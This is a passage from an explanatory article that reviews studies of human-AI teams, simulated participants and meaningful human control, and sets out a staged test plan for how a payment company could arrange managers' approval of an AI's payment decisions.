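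That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because all the set-ups faced the same 38 tasks. A task that is hard for one team is likely to be hard for another, and comparing the teams task by task removes this source of variation. If the two teams' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the range would be about 0.02 to 0.24. Kotalwar and colleagues give a standard error for each set-up but not for the difference. The difference between the two teams is also the largest of several, and such differences tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

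The smaller differences are even weaker evidence. The best team's lead of only 0.05 over the AI alone could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall from 0.71 to 0.63 in the unstructured team. The study therefore gives some evidence that structure helps a team of three, but little evidence that the team is better than the AI alone.

Judging by the logs, gates might help by giving specialists' knowledge more influence on the decision. In the task about houses and daggers, both specialists in the unstructured team contributed, but the agent still based its answer on an unsuitable criterion. In the team with its own gates, the data specialist had to approve the evidence and the researcher had to confirm that the answer matched the question before the agent edited it. Similarly, a clerk in a payment team who knows that a supplier has just changed banks might mention it in a chat, where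 nobody acts on it. If the clerk has to approve any payment to that supplier, the information affects the decision.

This coordination took more messages, which rose from 6.1 per session in the unstructured team of three to 18 in the team with a record and its own gates, while the number of other actions barely changed. On a separate measure of how well the evidence in the log supported the final answer, the AI alone averaged 0.28 and the best-scoring team 0.23, although that difference may also be due to chance.

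The experiment provides little evidence about independent checking, because every approver was another copy of the proposer's model. It also combined all mistakes into one score, whereas a payment company needs to distinguish wrongful acceptances from wrongful rejections. Kotalwar and colleagues present their simulation as a way to find ideas worth testing with people.

### What seven health professionals did

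An approval arrangement also affects how people feel about the decisions, and a simulated participant can describe those feelings but not experience them. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of meaningful human control in which seven people with healthcare experience assigned simulated patients in a pandemic to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were not enough beds for everyone, and patients who waited too long got worse.

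Participants first sorted 16 patients alone, then worked with an AI agent in three more rounds. In the first, the agent gave advice and the participant made every decision. In the second, the agent handled routine cases and referred moral choices, such as who should get the last bed, to the participant. The participant could change this division of work. In the third, the agent made all the decisions according to priorities the participant had set in a questionnaire, and the participant could only watch.

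A patient with severe symptoms started with 3 points and needed 2.5 for intensive care. Preferences about age, profession, gender and family situation could each add or subtract 0.25 points, so a severely ill patient who ranked lower on three of them could end up on an ordinary ward.

Participants said they had enough control when the agent only advised, and they all felt responsible for the patients. Yet many changed their minds when the agent disagreed. They thought its advice reflected the judgment of other doctors, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best." But the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten non-experts, so a participant could feel in control while deferring to people who knew less.

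When the agent took the routine cases, participants' average rating of how responsible they felt fell from about 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. Most participants found it hard to keep track of all the patients. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients too, because each bed it filled was one they could no longer use. The aviation models predict this extra monitoring. Two participants trusted the agent to follow their priorities and felt less pressure. All participants valued being able to override the division of cases.

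None of the participants were comfortable when the agent decided everything. They all disliked being unable to overrule it and did not feel responsible for its decisions. Four were not motivated to supervise it because the fast pace was stressful and made it hard to keep track of the patients. Participants also had little time to read the agent's explanations. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients.

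With seven participants, the study can reveal problems but not how common they are. Everyone also tried the arrangements in the same order, so fatigue or practice may explain some of the differences. The researchers relied mainly on interviews and ratings and did not compare how many patients were sent to the wrong place under each arrangement. Participants rated the realism of the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100, which is encouraging, but no real patients depended on their decisions.

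More recent experiments with real people, such as the 2026 drone study with 274 participants and Anthropic's test of 1,053 software testers, have larger samples but don't compare whole ways of dividing the work. They measure how people respond to fewer options or a dangerous request.

### Can simulated participants replace real ones?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulated users differ from real ones. They used 165 customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent served 451 people recruited online and 31 language models playing customers.

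The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so a company that relied on the most favourable simulator would underestimate how often the agent fails. The agent completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It completed fewer with four models specially trained to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

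Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones because they tended to give all the relevant details at once and stay polite when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people. A simulated clerk might similarly attach every document and answer every question, while a real clerk may leave out details and write only "same as last month".

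Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Better general ability did not reliably make a model a better simulator, so newer models may not close the gap just by being more capable. Telling one model how people differ from simulators made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

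Simulated users are also unreliable judges of the result. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversation as more human and more worth repeating than real users did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The automatic score had problems too, since people thought 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful.

These measurements concern customers rather than approvers, and the participants were playing a role, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a payment team. There is also reason to doubt simulated managers in particular, because a language model does not get tired, fear dismissal or lose a bonus over a €48,000 mistake. It can be instructed to act tired, but the results then depend on how accurately it imitates a tired manager.

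Such errors can lead the company to choose the wrong arrangement because they affect some arrangements more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company compares sending the manager all 35 payments a day with sending only the riskiest five, which include 60% of the bad payments. A simulated manager catches 80% of the bad payments it reads, however many it reads, so the test finds that reviewing everything catches 80% of all bad payments and reviewing the riskiest five catches 48%. Suppose a real manager also catches 80% when reading five payments a day, but only 40% when reading 35. Reviewing everything would then catch 40%, less than the 48% caught by reviewing the riskiest five, and a company that relied on the test would choose the worse arrangement.

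Researchers who try to make simulated teams more realistic may build the result into the simulation. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the control-room crews in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It measured how often junior members suppress doubts and how far pressure from a superior spreads, which a payment company might also want to know. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its mistake, close to the historical 138.

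This match is weak evidence that the simulation would predict an unfamiliar accident, because the instructions already described each member's rank and tendency to defer. A moderator program also gave members hidden guidance when they departed from plausible historical behaviour, for example by recovering too early. Even so, the simulations passed only 43.5% and 52.6% of the researchers' checks for resemblance to the two accidents.

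In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that a convincing role-play does not show that a model decides as a person would. They also warn that the order in which members act, or the information they start with, can determine the result. For instance, if a simulated manager always speaks after the AI, an effect attributed to the manager's character may come from the speaking order.

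Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review the use of language models in social simulation in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. They consider the models defensible for exploring hypotheses if the general pattern holds across repeated runs, reworded instructions and different models, and if real evidence could contradict it. They regard precise numerical predictions as unsupported. Kotalwar and colleagues' experiment meets these conditions only in part, because it repeated its runs but used only one model for the participants.

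### A test plan for the payment team

The payment company can begin on paper by listing, for each arrangement, who can stop a payment, what that person sees, how long they have and who must explain a bad payment afterwards. It should change or drop any arrangement that holds the manager responsible for payments only the AI sees. For the remaining arrangements, it can then calculate errors and costs across a range of plausible correlations and copying rates. If one arrangement is best across the whole range, the company doesn't need to measure those values precisely.

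Next, the company should collect test payments. Known frauds are a biased sample because they exclude undetected ones, so the company should add invented frauds, including some in which every document matches a falsified supplier file. The test set should also include payments the AI would clear and payments it would flag.

Wang gives an example of how testing only flagged cases can mislead. Flagged and unflagged cases are equally common, and both start with a 20% error rate. A change lowers the rate on flagged cases to 10%, while the rate on unflagged cases might fall to 10% or rise to 50%. The overall error rate could therefore be 10% or 30%, but a test of flagged cases would give the same result either way.

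Simulated participants can then rehearse awkward situations, such as a sick manager, an AI that returns no verdict, or a clerk and an agent with conflicting instructions. These rehearsals are meant to find payments that get stuck or warnings that reach nobody. The company should repeat the runs with different wording and at least two models, and have someone read the logs. It should not use the simulated manager's detection rate to estimate a real manager's.

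Real approvers should then work in a copy of the payment system. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking from the simulation holds. Wang suggests randomly varying whether reviewers see an earlier verdict before they commit to their own, and recording both their first and final judgments.

The most informative cases for series approval are bad payments that the AI accepts, because only the manager can still stop them. In the earlier copying example, a manager accepts 20% of these under blind review and 60% after seeing the AI's approval. With 40 such payments under each condition, the company would expect 8 wrongful acceptances in the first and 24 in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

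If these 80 payments are mixed with 920 others, four people reading 35 payments a day would need about seven working days. Some of those days should have month-end deadlines. In a few cases, the approver should receive a message from the head of finance pressing for the release of a doubtful payment, to test whether the approver refuses. Bad payments would still be far more common than in real work, which may keep people unusually alert. The comparison between conditions is therefore more trustworthy than the detection rate in either condition.

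The company should decide beforehand how it will weigh the results. Suppose the test confirms the copying example. Over 10,000 payments, of which 100 are bad, blind review lets through 2 bad payments instead of 6 but stops about 446 more good ones. The manager must also read the 1,080 payments that the AI rejects, because a manager who received only accepted payments would know the AI's verdict. At €15 per review and €20 per wrongful rejection, blind review costs about €25,000 more a year, so it is worthwhile if the average bad payment loses more than about €6,300.

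The company can introduce the chosen arrangement live for small payments first, with planted errors like those suggested earlier. A live trial includes the fatigue and boredom of ordinary work, which a seven-day exercise may miss. The company should also record any refusals that a superior later reverses.

Results become outdated when the AI model changes or fraudsters find a new method. In a separate simulation of choosing between workflows, Wang found that keeping all past evidence helped while conditions were stable but delayed the switch to a different workflow once it became the best one. The payment company should record the model version and type of fraud with each result, and repeat the relevant tests when either changes.
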